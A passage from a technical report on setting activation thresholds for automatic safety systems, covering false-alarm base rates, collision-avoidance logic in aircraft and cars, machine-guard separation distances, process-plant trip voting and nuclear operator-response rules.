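Suppose the base rate, the proportion of situations that are dangerous, is 1 in 10,000, and an agent acts in 99 per cent of dangerous situations and 0.1 per cent of safe ones. Among a million situations, it acts in 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 safe ones. Only 99 of its roughly 1,099 activations, or 9 per cent, are needed.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) showed in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that even a sensitive system in a car, with a low false-alarm rate, can produce mostly false warnings because collisions are so rare. Detecting more dangers barely helps. In their example, perfect detection would raise the proportion of warnings that were needed from 9.0 to 9.1 per cent, while cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its value would raise it to about half.

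The table below applies the cost rule to the danger score described earlier, again for a million situations, 100 of them dangerous. The last two columns show the agent's total benefit compared with having no agent.

| Threshold | Needed activations | Unneeded activations | Proportion needed | Benefit if B = 1,000C | Benefit if B = 10C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 99.8 | 6,209 | 1.6% | 93,600C | −5,200C |
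| 3.09 | 99.0 | 1,000 | 9% | 98,000C | −10C |
| 3.5 | 97.2 | 233 | 29% | 97,000C | 740C |
| 4.0 | 92.2 | 32 | 74% | 92,100C | 890C |

If B is 1,000 times C, a threshold of 3.09 is close to the best possible, although ten out of eleven activations are unneeded. If B is only 10 times C, the same agent does slightly more harm than good, and the designer should raise the threshold to about 4. The low proportion of needed activations does not show whether the threshold is wrong, but users experience it and may decide that the agent is unreliable even when its designer has chosen the threshold well.

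*Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a study of imperfect alerts, describes the cry-wolf effect, in which frequent false alarms lead people to ignore automated advice. It cites earlier theoretical work by Sorkin and Woods, who found that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only if the false-alarm rate is fairly low. An agent that acts by itself does not need a person to respond, so it can tolerate more false alarms, although people may switch it off if there are too many.

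A false-alarm rate also means little without a definition of what counts as one situation. If a monitor checks the road ten times a second and each check independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the car will brake unnecessarily about every 100 seconds. A rate of 0.1 per cent for each encounter with another vehicle would be far more tolerable.

### Comparing a person with a machine

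Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, use expected value to decide whether a person or a machine should respond to a failure. Their method requires the miss and false-alarm rates of each, the base rate, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. Let p be the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. With the costs used here, the machine is the better choice when

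pB(m_person − m_machine) > (1 − p)C(f_machine − f_person).

The left side is the benefit from the extra dangers the machine catches, and the right side is the harm from its extra false alarms. Suppose the machine is the agent above, with a threshold of 3.09, and that a person misses 20 per cent of dangers but has a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent. In a million situations, the machine has one miss and 1,000 false alarms, and the person has 20 misses and 100 false alarms. If B is 1,000C, the machine's errors do 2,000C of harm and the person's do 20,100C. If B is 10C, the totals are 1,010C and 300C, so the person is the better choice. The totals are equal when B is about 47C.

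People may therefore disagree about automation because they differ over how much an unneeded activation matters, even if they agree on how well people and machines perform. The comparison also treats person and machine as alternatives, whereas a backup agent works alongside a person. If their misses were independent, only 0.2 per cent of dangers would be missed by both.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, analyse a system that supports a driver who has failed to brake. The computer has to recognise that the traffic situation is unsafe and that the driver is not braking. If it only warns, the driver also has to respond in time:

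P(warning prevents the accident) = P(detects danger) × P(detects inaction) × P(driver responds)

P(automatic braking prevents the accident) = P(detects danger) × P(detects inaction)

If the computer gets each judgement right 99 per cent of the time and 80 per cent of drivers respond, a warning prevents 78 per cent of accidents and automatic braking prevents 98 per cent. Removing the need for the driver to respond can't make prevention less likely in this model, which assumes that the brakes always work and that the warning and the braking use the same threshold.

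The two systems also make the same number of mistakes in safe traffic, but false braking can cause a rear-end collision, while a false warning is merely annoying. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that the computer could reduce false braking by collecting information for longer before it acts. A warning system can't wait as long, because the driver still needs time to respond.

### Who should decide to abandon a take-off

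When an engine fails during a take-off run, the standard rule is to stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1 and to continue otherwise. An aircraft that begins to stop above V1 may run off the end of the runway. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) describes a mathematical model of this decision. In the model, the engine-failure alert may be false, and the pilot may judge it true or false, correctly or not, or may hesitate. A pilot who hesitates follows a policy of either trusting the alert and treating the engine as failed, or distrusting it and treating the engine as working.

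The model assigns costs to stopping unnecessarily, to overrunning the runway, and to taking off when the aircraft should have stopped, which means dumping fuel and making an emergency landing. It then compares the expected loss with the pilot and with an automated system in charge:

| When the alert comes | Lower expected loss |
|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Pilot |
| Near V1, but a pilot who does not hesitate can begin stopping in time | Depends on the circumstances |
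| So near V1 that only the automated system can begin stopping in time | Depends on the circumstances |
| Too late for either to begin stopping before V1 | Automated system |

In all four cases, a hesitating pilot does at least as well by distrusting the alert as by trusting it. At low speed, the pilot has time to recognise a false alert. When it is too late for anyone to stop, continuing is the right choice whether or not the engine has failed, and the automated system continues without hesitating. Speed alone doesn't determine who should act, because even when only the automated system can react in time, it may stop for a false alert.

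Inagaki concluded in the original 2000 paper that authority over the decision should pass between the pilot and the computer according to the situation, rather than always belonging to one of them. The result depends partly on what the pilot sees. If the cockpit displayed "Go" or "Abort" instead of reporting an engine failure, the expected losses in the last case would be equal. In a flight simulator, though, some pilots with this display still overran the runway, and none did when the computer could take over.

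This conclusion conflicts with human-centred automation, which holds that "the human must be maintained as the final authority over the automation". The person is usually responsible for the outcome and may know something the machine does not. A machine that acts on its own judgement can also surprise its operator, who then has to work out what it is doing and why. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automating a process may add to its operator's problems instead of removing them. More recently, the aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett objected to treating autonomy as an independent actor that "grabs the controls" while people passively oversee it, and called for designs that coordinate the two roles (*Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Aerospace America).

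Inagaki and Sheridan reply that authority is of little use to someone who has no time to exercise it, and that it may be unwise to blame an operator for failing to act when there was too little time for a human to decide. Their argument is convincing for emergencies in which the person has done nothing, but weaker when the agent blocks something the person is deliberately doing, such as changing lanes, because the person may have a reason that the computer can't detect. In a driving simulator, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but were less willing to let the computer block their steering.

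For lane changes, Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish hard protection, which temporarily ignores the driver's steering, from soft protection, which stiffens the wheel but lets the driver override it with enough force. Hard protection prevents more accidents in their model, since soft protection works only if the driver gives way. Soft protection leaves the driver with final authority and makes the computer's mistakes less harmful. When there is no time for a veto, Inagaki proposes that the agent announce the action as it begins. He places this at level 6.5 on Sheridan's scale of automation, between allowing a veto and informing the person afterwards.

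### How ACAS X computes its thresholds

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It extends both flight paths in straight lines and estimates how soon and how closely the aircraft will pass. If both the time and the distance are small, it looks for a manoeuvre that would separate the aircraft, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds. TCAS doesn't take control, but choosing its threshold is the same problem as choosing one for a backup agent.

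Engineers wrote the TCAS rules by hand and added many exceptions for noisy sensors and unpredictable pilots. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which helped develop TCAS, says that the justification for some rules "has been lost". A later update with only a few changes took nearly six years to develop and validate.

Its intended successor, ACAS X, starts from costs and probabilities. This improves on the cost rule above, which assumes that the agent must act now or never. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a collision and B is 1,000C. Acting now has an expected benefit of 0.01 × 1,000C − 0.99C = 9.01C, so under the cost rule the agent should act. But suppose that in one second the monitor will know for certain whether the danger is real, and that a recovery started then would keep 95 per cent of its benefit.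 Waiting has an expected benefit of 0.01 × 950C = 9.5C, so the agent should wait. If the delay reduced the benefit to 80 per cent, waiting would be worth only 8C, and the agent should act now.

*Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes* (Winder and Kuchar, 2004) showed how to include such future choices in an alerting system. A Markov decision process is a model made up of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward or penalty for each step. The designer specifies these, and a computer finds the action in each state with the best expected total of rewards and penalties. In simulated aircraft encounters, the resulting logic matched or outperformed logic from existing methods in preventing incidents and avoiding unnecessary alerts.

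*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how ACAS X applies the method. Each state describes the positions and speeds of the aircraft, and the model may need as many as 10 million states. The actions are the possible instructions to the pilot, including no instruction. The model assigns a very large penalty to a near collision and a small one to an alert. It adds a further penalty for reversing an instruction or demanding a steeper climb.

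The computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach, when it is clear which states are collisions. One step earlier, for each action, it averages the penalties of the states that could follow, weighted by their probabilities, and adds the penalty for the action itself. It records the action with the lowest total and that total, then moves back another step. This technique, called dynamic programming, accounts for all possible futures without listing them. The calculation takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produces a table of about 300 megabytes.

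In flight, the system estimates the probability of each possible state once a second and uses the table to find the best action. The activation threshold is the boundary in the table between states where it is best not to alert and states where it is better to alert, so nobody chooses it directly. The boundary can have a shape that few people would choose by hand. In a simplified version of the model, for example, the best action with less than five seconds left is not to alert, presumably because the pilot could no longer respond in time.

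People still choose the costs. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes nine rounds of adjustment over fifteen months. The first three versions produced fewer alerts than TCAS but more of the disruptive kind that require a climb or descent. The team therefore raised the general cost of alerting and added a cost for instructions that differ greatly from what the aircraft is already doing. In simulations, the final version had a 59 per cent lower risk of near collision than TCAS and issued 28 per cent fewer disruptive alerts.

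The team adjusted the costs until the system behaved acceptably, rather than measuring how much harm an alert does, and required it to match or beat TCAS on every measure. The old hand-set rules of TCAS therefore still influenced the new thresholds. The advantage is that engineers can see the remaining judgements in a short list of costs, change one and recompute the whole table.

*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) applies the same framework to an agent that takes control itself. The agent monitors a six-rotor drone and can cut its motors and open a parachute. Leaving the permitted area carries a penalty of 1, and opening the parachute carries a penalty of α, which the designer chooses. If the parachute always kept the drone inside the area, an unneeded activation would add α to the penalty and a needed one would reduce it by 1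 − α. The cost rule then gives a threshold of α, so setting α to 0.05 would mean acting at a 5 per cent risk of leaving the area. The real agent also has to consider whether to wait, and it learns this by trial and error in a simulator because the drone's main controller is too opaque to model. The researchers limited the agent to a weighted sum of measurements, such as speed and distance to the boundary, so that people could check it.

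### Costs, base rates and changing behaviour

All these calculations require someone to put an unneeded activation and an accident on the same scale. People can reasonably disagree about how to do this, particularly when hard braking protects one driver but causes another to hit the car from behind. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that any single threshold would suit all drivers, since drivers differ in skill and in how they perceive risk.

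A rough estimate of the ratio of B to C may be enough if the sensors are good. In the danger-score example, a designer who assumes that B is 1,000C loses less than 1 per cent of the achievable benefit if the true figure is 300C or 3,000C. But the best threshold for 3,000C produces about four times as many unneeded activations as the best one for 300C. An error in this estimate may therefore have little effect on safety but a large effect on whether people tolerate the agent.

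Base rates are difficult to measure because serious dangers are rare. If the true rate in the earlier example were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, only 1 per cent of activations would be needed, not 9 per cent. The developers of ACAS X could build their model of encounters from nine months of US radar recordings, but a new kind of agent has no such record. Using the agent doesn't fully solve the problem, because it is hard to tell afterwards whether an alert was needed, as Winder and Kuchar note.

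The calculations also assume that people behave as the model predicts. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that logic designed for pilots who always respond in the same way can become less safe when they do not. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) cites a survey in which pilots reported deliberately not following about a quarter of TCAS instructions. Designers can model this variation by giving each response a probability, as Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer did. It is harder to predict how those probabilities will change once people have used the system for a year.

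Suppose drivers miss 20 per cent of dangers and a new agent catches half of those. If the drivers stay as attentive as before, 10 per cent of dangers will get past both. But if they come to rely on the agent and miss 40 per cent, 20 per cent will get past both, and the agent will have prevented no accidents overall.

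## Calculated limits in factories and process plants

Factory engineers calculate how far a person could move before the machine stops, and set the activation threshold at least that far from the hazard. They seldom put a price on unneeded stops, and consider their cost only afterwards, if the distance needs more floor space than the factory has or interrupts the work too often.

### The distance between a sensor and a hazard

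A light curtain is a row of light beams that stops a machine when something interrupts one of them. For years, engineers calculated the minimum distance S between such a sensor and the hazard as

S = K·T + C.

K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the time from detection until the danger has ended, and C is how far a hand or arm can get past the sensor before triggering it. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s, the machine stops in 0.4 s, and the beams are so far apart that a whole arm (0.85 m) can pass between them. Then

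S = 1.6 × 0.4 + 0.85 = 0.64 + 0.85 = 1.49 m.

The current edition of the standard for this calculation, ISO 13855, dates from November 2024. In it, ISO (2024) renamed the minimum distance the "separation distance" and replaced C with two separate terms. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the new formula:

S = K·T + D_DS + Z.

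D_DS is the furthest a body part can reach over, under or through the detection zone without triggering the sensor. Z covers measurement errors, worn brakes and similar uncertainties. K is still 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for arm movements, and the allowance for an arm that the sensor can't reliably detect is still 0.85 m. The distance in the example is therefore still 1.49 m, but only if Z is zero. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from Germany's accident insurers, covers a camera system mounted above a robot. It adds 50 mm for errors in locating the person and 70 mm for the smallest object the camera can detect. These additions increase the distance in the example to 1.61 m.

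Engineers can find T by stopping the machine ten times and taking the longest time. They can also calculate it by adding the response time of the controls, the time the machine takes to stop and a tolerance. Every extra tenth of a second adds 16 cm to the distance.

A better sensor can save more space than a faster brake. In DGUV's examples, where T is 0.3 s, a camera that detects only objects at least 200 mm wide must be 1,580 mm from the hazard, and one that detects 70 mm objects must be 1,450 mm away. A camera that detects 55 mm objects can be 973 mm away, because it detects an arm once the elbow enters the zone, so only the forearm and hand can get past it. Going from 70 mm to 55 mm saves as much space as making the machine stop instantly would. Around a robot with a reach of 1 m, it shrinks the circle that people must keep out of from 18.9 to 12.2 square metres.

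ISO describes the formula's approach speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience", but it excludes running, jumping and falling, and covers only people aged 14 and over. Someone running at 4 m/s would cover 1.6 m while the machine in the first example was stopping, and would need a distance of 2.45 m instead of 1.49 m.

A detection zone must also end above the floor, because otherwise small measurement errors would make the system detect the floor as an intruder and stop the machine. But a gap lets somebody crawl underneath. The 2010 edition allowed a gap of up to 300 mm. The new one allows 200 mm, or 300 mm if a risk assessment shows that this is safe enough. Markus Erdorf of the sensor maker Leuze explains in *New guidelines for safer sensor positioning* (Controls, Drives & Automation, 2025) that the committee also limited the space between beams to 400 mm, to stop people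 climbing through. Access barriers with only two beams no longer comply. The committee made its changes after looking at workplace accidents.

Protective stops usually stay latched until someone presses a reset button. Engineers must now also calculate the distance to this button, so that nobody can press it from inside the danger zone.

### Robots that work beside people

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, absorbed an earlier specification for collaborative robots, which work near people without a fence. IBF Solutions, a compliance consultancy, lists three ways of working under the new edition: a person guides the robot by hand, the robot keeps its distance from people, or the robot may touch people but only gently.

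Keeping a distance is called speed and separation monitoring. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), a comparison of the old and new editions, notes that the distance formulas now stand in an annex that is binding, where the earlier specification was only guidance. In outline, the robot must keep at least

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + B + C + Z

from the person. The person moves at speed v_h for the whole time that the system takes to react (T_r) and the robot takes to stop (T_s). The robot continues at its own speed v_r until it reacts, and then travels a braking distance B. C and Z have the same purposes as before.

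A robot arm that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and brakes in 0.3 s travels 0.25 m before it stops, while a person approaching it covers 0.64 m. Adding 0.85 m for the person's reach and 0.12 m for uncertainty gives a separation distance of 1.86 m. If the arm slows to 0.25 m/s and brakes equally hard, the distance falls by only 0.58 m, to 1.28 m, because the allowances for reach and uncertainty stay the same.

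Many installations therefore slow the robot gradually. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a laser scanner watches an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot stops when the person is at distance d₀ or closer, and runs at full speed beyond d₁. In between, it runs at the fraction

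s = (d − d₀)/(d₁ − d₀)

of full speed. Suppose the fields end at 1.5 m and 2.5 m, and a worker stands 2 m away. The robot runs at half speed, so a movement that normally takes 20 s takes 40 s. If a cautious engineer moves both boundaries out by 25 cm, the robot slows to a quarter of full speed and the movement takes 80 s. The same change costs nothing if the worker normally stands 3 m away. The researchers accordingly track where people stand in an existing robot cell, build a map of the most occupied places, and use it to propose new fields. They compare the old and new arrangements by cost, cycle time and floor space.

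Complete stops can also take up a lot of working time. If a robot loses 15 s per stop and stops 12 times an hour, it loses 5 per cent of its working time. If a larger field overlaps a walkway and causes 60 stops an hour, the loss is 25 per cent.

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* that some of these stops are unnecessary, because the usual calculation assumes that a person keeps walking at the same speed. If a worker approaches at 1.6 m/s but is slowing at 2 m/s² to stop at a bench, the usual calculation predicts that they will cover 1.28 m in the next 0.8 s, when they will actually cover 0.64 m. Parma and colleagues include the person's acceleration in a control barrier function, the kind of filter described earlier, which predicts the smallest gap that would occur while the robot stops. They tested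 two versions against a standard industrial module, in simulation and on a real robot arm. The version that mainly adjusted the robot's speed strayed 63 per cent less from the planned path than the one that made larger evasive movements. That figure compares the two new versions with each other, so it doesn't show how many stops either one avoided. The prediction also depends on the worker continuing to slow down.

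A larger margin can even reduce safety if people stop respecting it. DGUV reports that some workers in its studies kept well clear of detection zones, while others took the shortest route and accepted a stop if little production was lost. Frequent unwanted stops also give workers a reason to defeat the guard. DGUV recommends fitting the zone closely around the hazard and keeping its corners out of natural walking paths. In its tests, floor markings combined with a warning area reduced accidental entries.

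### Limits on contact force

When a robot may touch people, the limits apply to force and pressure. They depend on which part of the body the robot touches and on whether the person can move away or is pinned against a surface.

Engineers can turn a force limit into a speed limit. In a collision, the energy of motion, ½mv², compresses the body and any padding like a spring of stiffness k, which stores F²/(2k). Setting the two equal gives the highest allowable speed:

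v = F/√(mk).

Here m is the effective mass of the robot and body part together. With illustrative values of 150 N for the force limit, 3 kg for the mass and 50,000 N/m for the stiffness, the robot may move at up to 0.39 m/s. Padding that cuts the stiffness to a quarter doubles the allowable speed.

Stopping the robot when it senses contact can't replace the speed limit. In this example, the force peaks about 12 milliseconds after contact, long before a system with a reaction time of 100 milliseconds could brake. Sensing contact is more useful for keeping the robot from continuing to press on somebody it has pinned.

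The 2025 edition includes an annex on measuring these forces in the worst case, using specified springs and damping materials to represent the body. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* points out that the annex is informative, so engineers do not have to follow it, and that recent biomechanical studies have examined the method critically.

### Trip set points

In a chemical plant, the usual backup agent is a trip system. Sensors measure pressure, temperature or level, and a controller closes valves or stops pumps when a reading reaches the activation threshold, called the trip set point.

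Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives the example of a pipeline that can withstand 139 bar upstream but only 48 bar downstream. Three pressure sensors and two shutdown valves protect the weaker section. The valves have to close before the pressure reaches 48 bar, so the set point must be lower:

set point = safety limit − (rate of rise × response time) − measurement error.

If the pressure can rise by 0.5 bar a second, the system takes 4 s to shut off the flow, and the sensors may read 0.5 bar too low, the highest acceptable set point is 48 − 2 − 0.5 = 45.5 bar.

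Suppose the pressure sometimes reaches 45 bar in normal operation, half a bar below the set point. If the valves wear and take 6 s to close, the set point has to fall to 44.5 bar, and ordinary fluctuations will shut the plant down. These trips would be nuisance activations, since every sensor would be reading correctly, and adding sensors would not prevent them. The operator can repair the valves, smooth out the fluctuations or run the plant at lower pressure, which may reduce output.

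### Voting between sensors

A faulty sensor can fail to detect high pressure, which leads to a missed activation, or signal high pressure that isn't there, which leads to an erroneous activation, called a spurious trip. Process engineers measure missed activations by the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system will not act when needed, and erroneous ones by the number of spurious trips a year.

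With two sensors, the designer can let either one shut the plant down. Only one sensor then has to detect a real emergency, but a false reading from either will also stop the plant. If both must agree, a single false reading cannot stop the plant, but a single failed sensor can prevent a necessary shutdown. Two-out-of-three voting shuts the plant down when any two of three sensors detect an emergency, so one failed sensor can neither prevent a shutdown nor cause one.

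Let x be the rate of hidden failures multiplied by the time between tests. A sensor that fails between tests does so, on average, halfway through the interval, so a single sensor's probability of failure on demand is x/2. If either of two sensors can trigger the safety system, the system fails only when both sensors have failed, which has probability x²/3. If both must agree, one failed sensor is enough to disable the system, and the probability is x. Two-out-of-three voting fails when any two sensors have failed, and there are three such pairs, so the probability is x².

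Let s be the rate at which each sensor gives false alarms and R the time needed to repair it. One sensor causes spurious trips at a rate of s, and two sensors that can each cause a trip alone do so at a combined rate of 2s. If both must agree, one has to give a false alarm while the other is awaiting repair, so the rate is 2s²R. If two of three sensors must agree, any of the three can fail first and either of the others second, so the rate is 6s²R.

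These formulas assume that the sensors fail independently. But a frozen pipe or a calibration mistake may disable all of them at once, so Ye adds a term for such common causes. The table applies Ye's formulas to the single-device figures in Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), which are a 3.3 per cent probability of failure on demand and 4.5 spurious trips per million hours. It also assumes that 5 per cent of failures have a common cause and that repairs take 72 hours.

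| Arrangement | Missed activations per 1,000 demands | Average time between spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 33 | 25 years |
| Two sensors, either can trip | 3.0 | 13 years |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 66 | 500 years |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 5.6 | 490 years |

Two-out-of-three voting misses far fewer emergencies and causes far fewer spurious trips than a single sensor. Compared with two sensors that can each act alone, it misses almost twice as many emergencies but causes about one-fortieth as many spurious trips. Under the cost rule from the previous section, if a real emergency occurs once in ten years, the two-sensor design is better only when a missed activation does more than about 290 times as much harm as a spurious trip. An explosion could easily exceed that ratio. But testing the three sensors twice as often hardly changes the number of spurious trips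 and reduces missed activations to 1.8 per 1,000, fewer than the two-sensor design has when tested at the original rate.

Failures that affect several sensors at once limit how much voting can reduce spurious trips. Without these common-cause failures, the three-sensor system would trip spuriously about once in 13,000 years, not once in 490. Voting between sensors also doesn't prevent spurious trips caused by other parts of the system. In Ye's pipeline, closing either valve stops the flow, which helps in an emergency, but either valve can also close by itself, so two valves cause twice as many spurious closures as one.

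Ye observes that safety engineers often focus on missed activations and neglect spurious trips. The process industry's standard, IEC 61511, requires them to specify a maximum rate of spurious trips but gives no formula for calculating it. Spurious trips interrupt production and give operators a reason to bypass the system. Each one also requires a restart, which gives people another chance to make mistakes.

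### When engineers may rely on a person

Some plants have an alarm that tells an operator to act before the automatic trip does. Process engineers commonly assume that this response will fail at least one time in ten. They assume a rate as low as one in ten only if the alarm doesn't share the fault that caused the emergency, the operator has a clear instruction, and there is enough time to follow it. If the operator and the three-sensor system in the table failed independently, both would fail in about 0.6 of every 1,000 emergencies. An alarm that used the same three sensors would reduce failures much less.

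The nuclear industry has trained crews and full simulators, so it can make more favourable assumptions. In *Item B-17*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assumed that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 demands. For practised operators, it assumed one failure in 100 during the stressful early period of an emergency and one in 1,000 later.

By these figures, automation is a hundred times more reliable early on, but the NRC did not require more of it. In 1982, its staff estimated that automating half the early manual actions and a fifth of the later ones would cost $72 million across 143 plants and remove only 7 per cent of the risk attributed to operator error, partly because about 90 per cent of early actions were already automatic. The staff also warned that a more detailed analysis could change the benefit-to-cost ratio by a factor of ten to a hundred. They eventually closed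 the issue, citing better training, simulators and emergency procedures.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses a time limit instead. Under its guidance *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), safety systems should start automatically for faults that need a response in less than about 30 minutes. After they start, the plant should need no human help for about the same length of time. The time limit starts when the operators receive an indication of the problem.

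Suppose a new reactor's cooling must start within 50 minutes of an alarm. The crew needs 12 minutes to work out what has happened and 10 minutes to start the pumps, so it could finish in 22 minutes. But the designer may only count on the crew acting from the thirtieth minute, so the design must assume that cooling starts at 40 minutes, which is 10 minutes before the deadline. If the deadline were 35 minutes, the rule would require an automatic start, even though the crew could probably start the pumps in time.

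ONR acknowledges that the 30 minutes do not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The rule is based on the idea that people make the most mistakes just after an emergency begins, when many alarms sound and nobody yet understands the situation. The rule also makes designers provide enough cooling water and other capacity to cover this period. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests the same minimum for control-room actions and 60 minutes for work elsewhere in the plant.

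During the 30 minutes, operators may start a safety system early or restore a failed one, but they should not be able to switch off one that is responding correctly to a real demand. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically. ONR's arrangement gives operators a narrower override than the F-16 pilot has.

The rule allows exceptions for simple tasks. A crane driver may respond to an alarm much sooner, because the driver is already controlling the load, only a few faults are possible, and the response is always to stop.

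American practice relies more on measurement. NRC (2016) asks plants to time their crews in simulated emergencies before relying on a manual action. Every crew must finish within the time available, with a margin for uncertainty, and the plant must keep checking that later crews can still do so. A plant could therefore rely on a 22-minute action with a 35-minute deadline if all its crews were consistently fast enough. The industry's standard also seems to have moved towards measurement. According to GlobalSpec's summary, the 1994 edition specified minimum times that a design had to provide before it could rely on operators. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers methods for calculating, validating and tracking the time each action needs.

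Measured times are better evidence than a round number, but crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong. ONR's rule protects against a confused crew but makes less use of a good crew's ability. That seems sensible for a new plant, where automation is relatively cheap to include, but less so for an old plant that would need rebuilding. ONR accordingly assesses existing plants case by case.

### What an emergency stop button adds

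A person is usually too slow to replace a protective sensor. If a colleague sees someone walking towards a robot, takes a second to react and another second to reach the stop button, and the robot takes 0.4 s to halt, the walker covers 3.8 m before it stops, compared with 0.64 m with a light curtain. Machinery standards therefore allow the emergency stop only as an addition to guards and sensors.

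The button is useful for dangers the sensors were not designed to detect. ISO 13855, for example, does not cover flying fragments, fumes or electric arcs. A light curtain can't detect a part that has come loose inside the machine, though a person might hear it. The button can also stop a machine whose sensors have failed.

Engineers have to decide whether the stop button cuts the power immediately or brings the machine to a controlled standstill before cutting the power. Cutting the power immediately depends on the least equipment, but a spinning machine may take longer to coast to rest than to brake. A third method stops the movement and leaves the power on. It is mainly used for ordinary protective stops, because a fault could make a powered machine move again.

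### When stopping is dangerous

All these methods assume that a stopped machine is in a backup set, where it can remain safely. This is usually true of a welding robot bolted to the floor.

A nuclear reactor is safe after shutdown only if something continues to cool it. Shutting it down ends the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel goes on producing heat. After an hour, this heat is still about 1 per cent of the reactor's full power. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is enough to boil away 13 kg of water every second. The recovery action therefore has to include a supply of water and the means to deliver it, possibly for days.

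In March 2011, a tsunami cut off all power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. A year later, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered US plants to prepare for an indefinite loss of their permanent electricity supplies. Plants first rely on their installed equipment, then connect portable equipment stored on site, and finally bring in equipment from elsewhere until normal cooling returns. The first step can be automatic, but people have to move and connect the equipment in the later ones, so a reactor's backup agent can only bring the plant to a state that people then have to maintain.

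A walking robot has less time because it stays upright by continually adjusting its legs, and it falls if the power is cut. Suppose a robot 1.7 m tall has a sensor that cuts the power when someone comes within 1.49 m, the distance in the first example. If the robot falls forwards, it can land on that person.

The robot could crouch or sit down before switching off, but that takes longer than stopping a fixed arm. If detecting the person takes 0.1 s and crouching takes 2 s, the separation distance becomes 1.6 × 2.1 + 0.85 = 4.21 m, which makes it hard for the robot to work beside people. Crouching also needs working motors, balance sensors and software, any of which may have caused the emergency. Run-time assurance is attractive because the backup controller is simple, but a backup controller that can make the robot crouch is nearly as complicated as the controller it replaces.

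Existing standards do not deal with this problem. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, found in a report on humanoid robots that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or stays upright without actively balancing. BSI, Britain's standards body, notes that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and the standard for personal-care robots does not apply in factories. Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a 2025 presentation for the standards body ASTM, adds that current standards do not account for people who have had no training with robots.

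A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill part of the gap. It covers industrial robots that balance actively, whether on legs or wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft, an early version that national experts review. Novanta, a company in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would put publication in about mid-2028. The standard will apply only to industrial settings, although developers also promote humanoids for healthcare and public places.

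Companies already use such robots. AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026) reports that, without an established standard, users must bear the risk of injuries and damage when the robots fall. For now, a factory can keep people out of the reach of a falling robot, but this gives up much of the advantage of a machine designed to work in spaces built for people.

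## Simulation and flight tests of automatic ground collision avoidance

An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its backup agent has to fly it away from the ground. The distance this takes depends on the aircraft's speed, bank and rate of descent and on the terrain ahead, so engineers can't fix it in advance as they do for a light curtain. The agent has to recalculate its threshold throughout the flight, and developers use simulations and flight tests to check whether it acts at the right time.

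### From terrain map to recovery

Work on the F-16's system began in 1984, according to *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues). The first version used a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly below and so can't detect a hill ahead. In the early 1990s, engineers added the digital terrain map that the monitor now compares with its predicted recovery path.

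The system depends on a correct map. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a plan for certifying such systems in light aircraft, reports that nearly all the serious faults engineers first found in the military versions involved wrong, corrupted or missing map data. NASA's compressed map replaces the measured heights with sloping tiles, each placed above all the measurements it replaces, so compression can make the system act too early but not too late.

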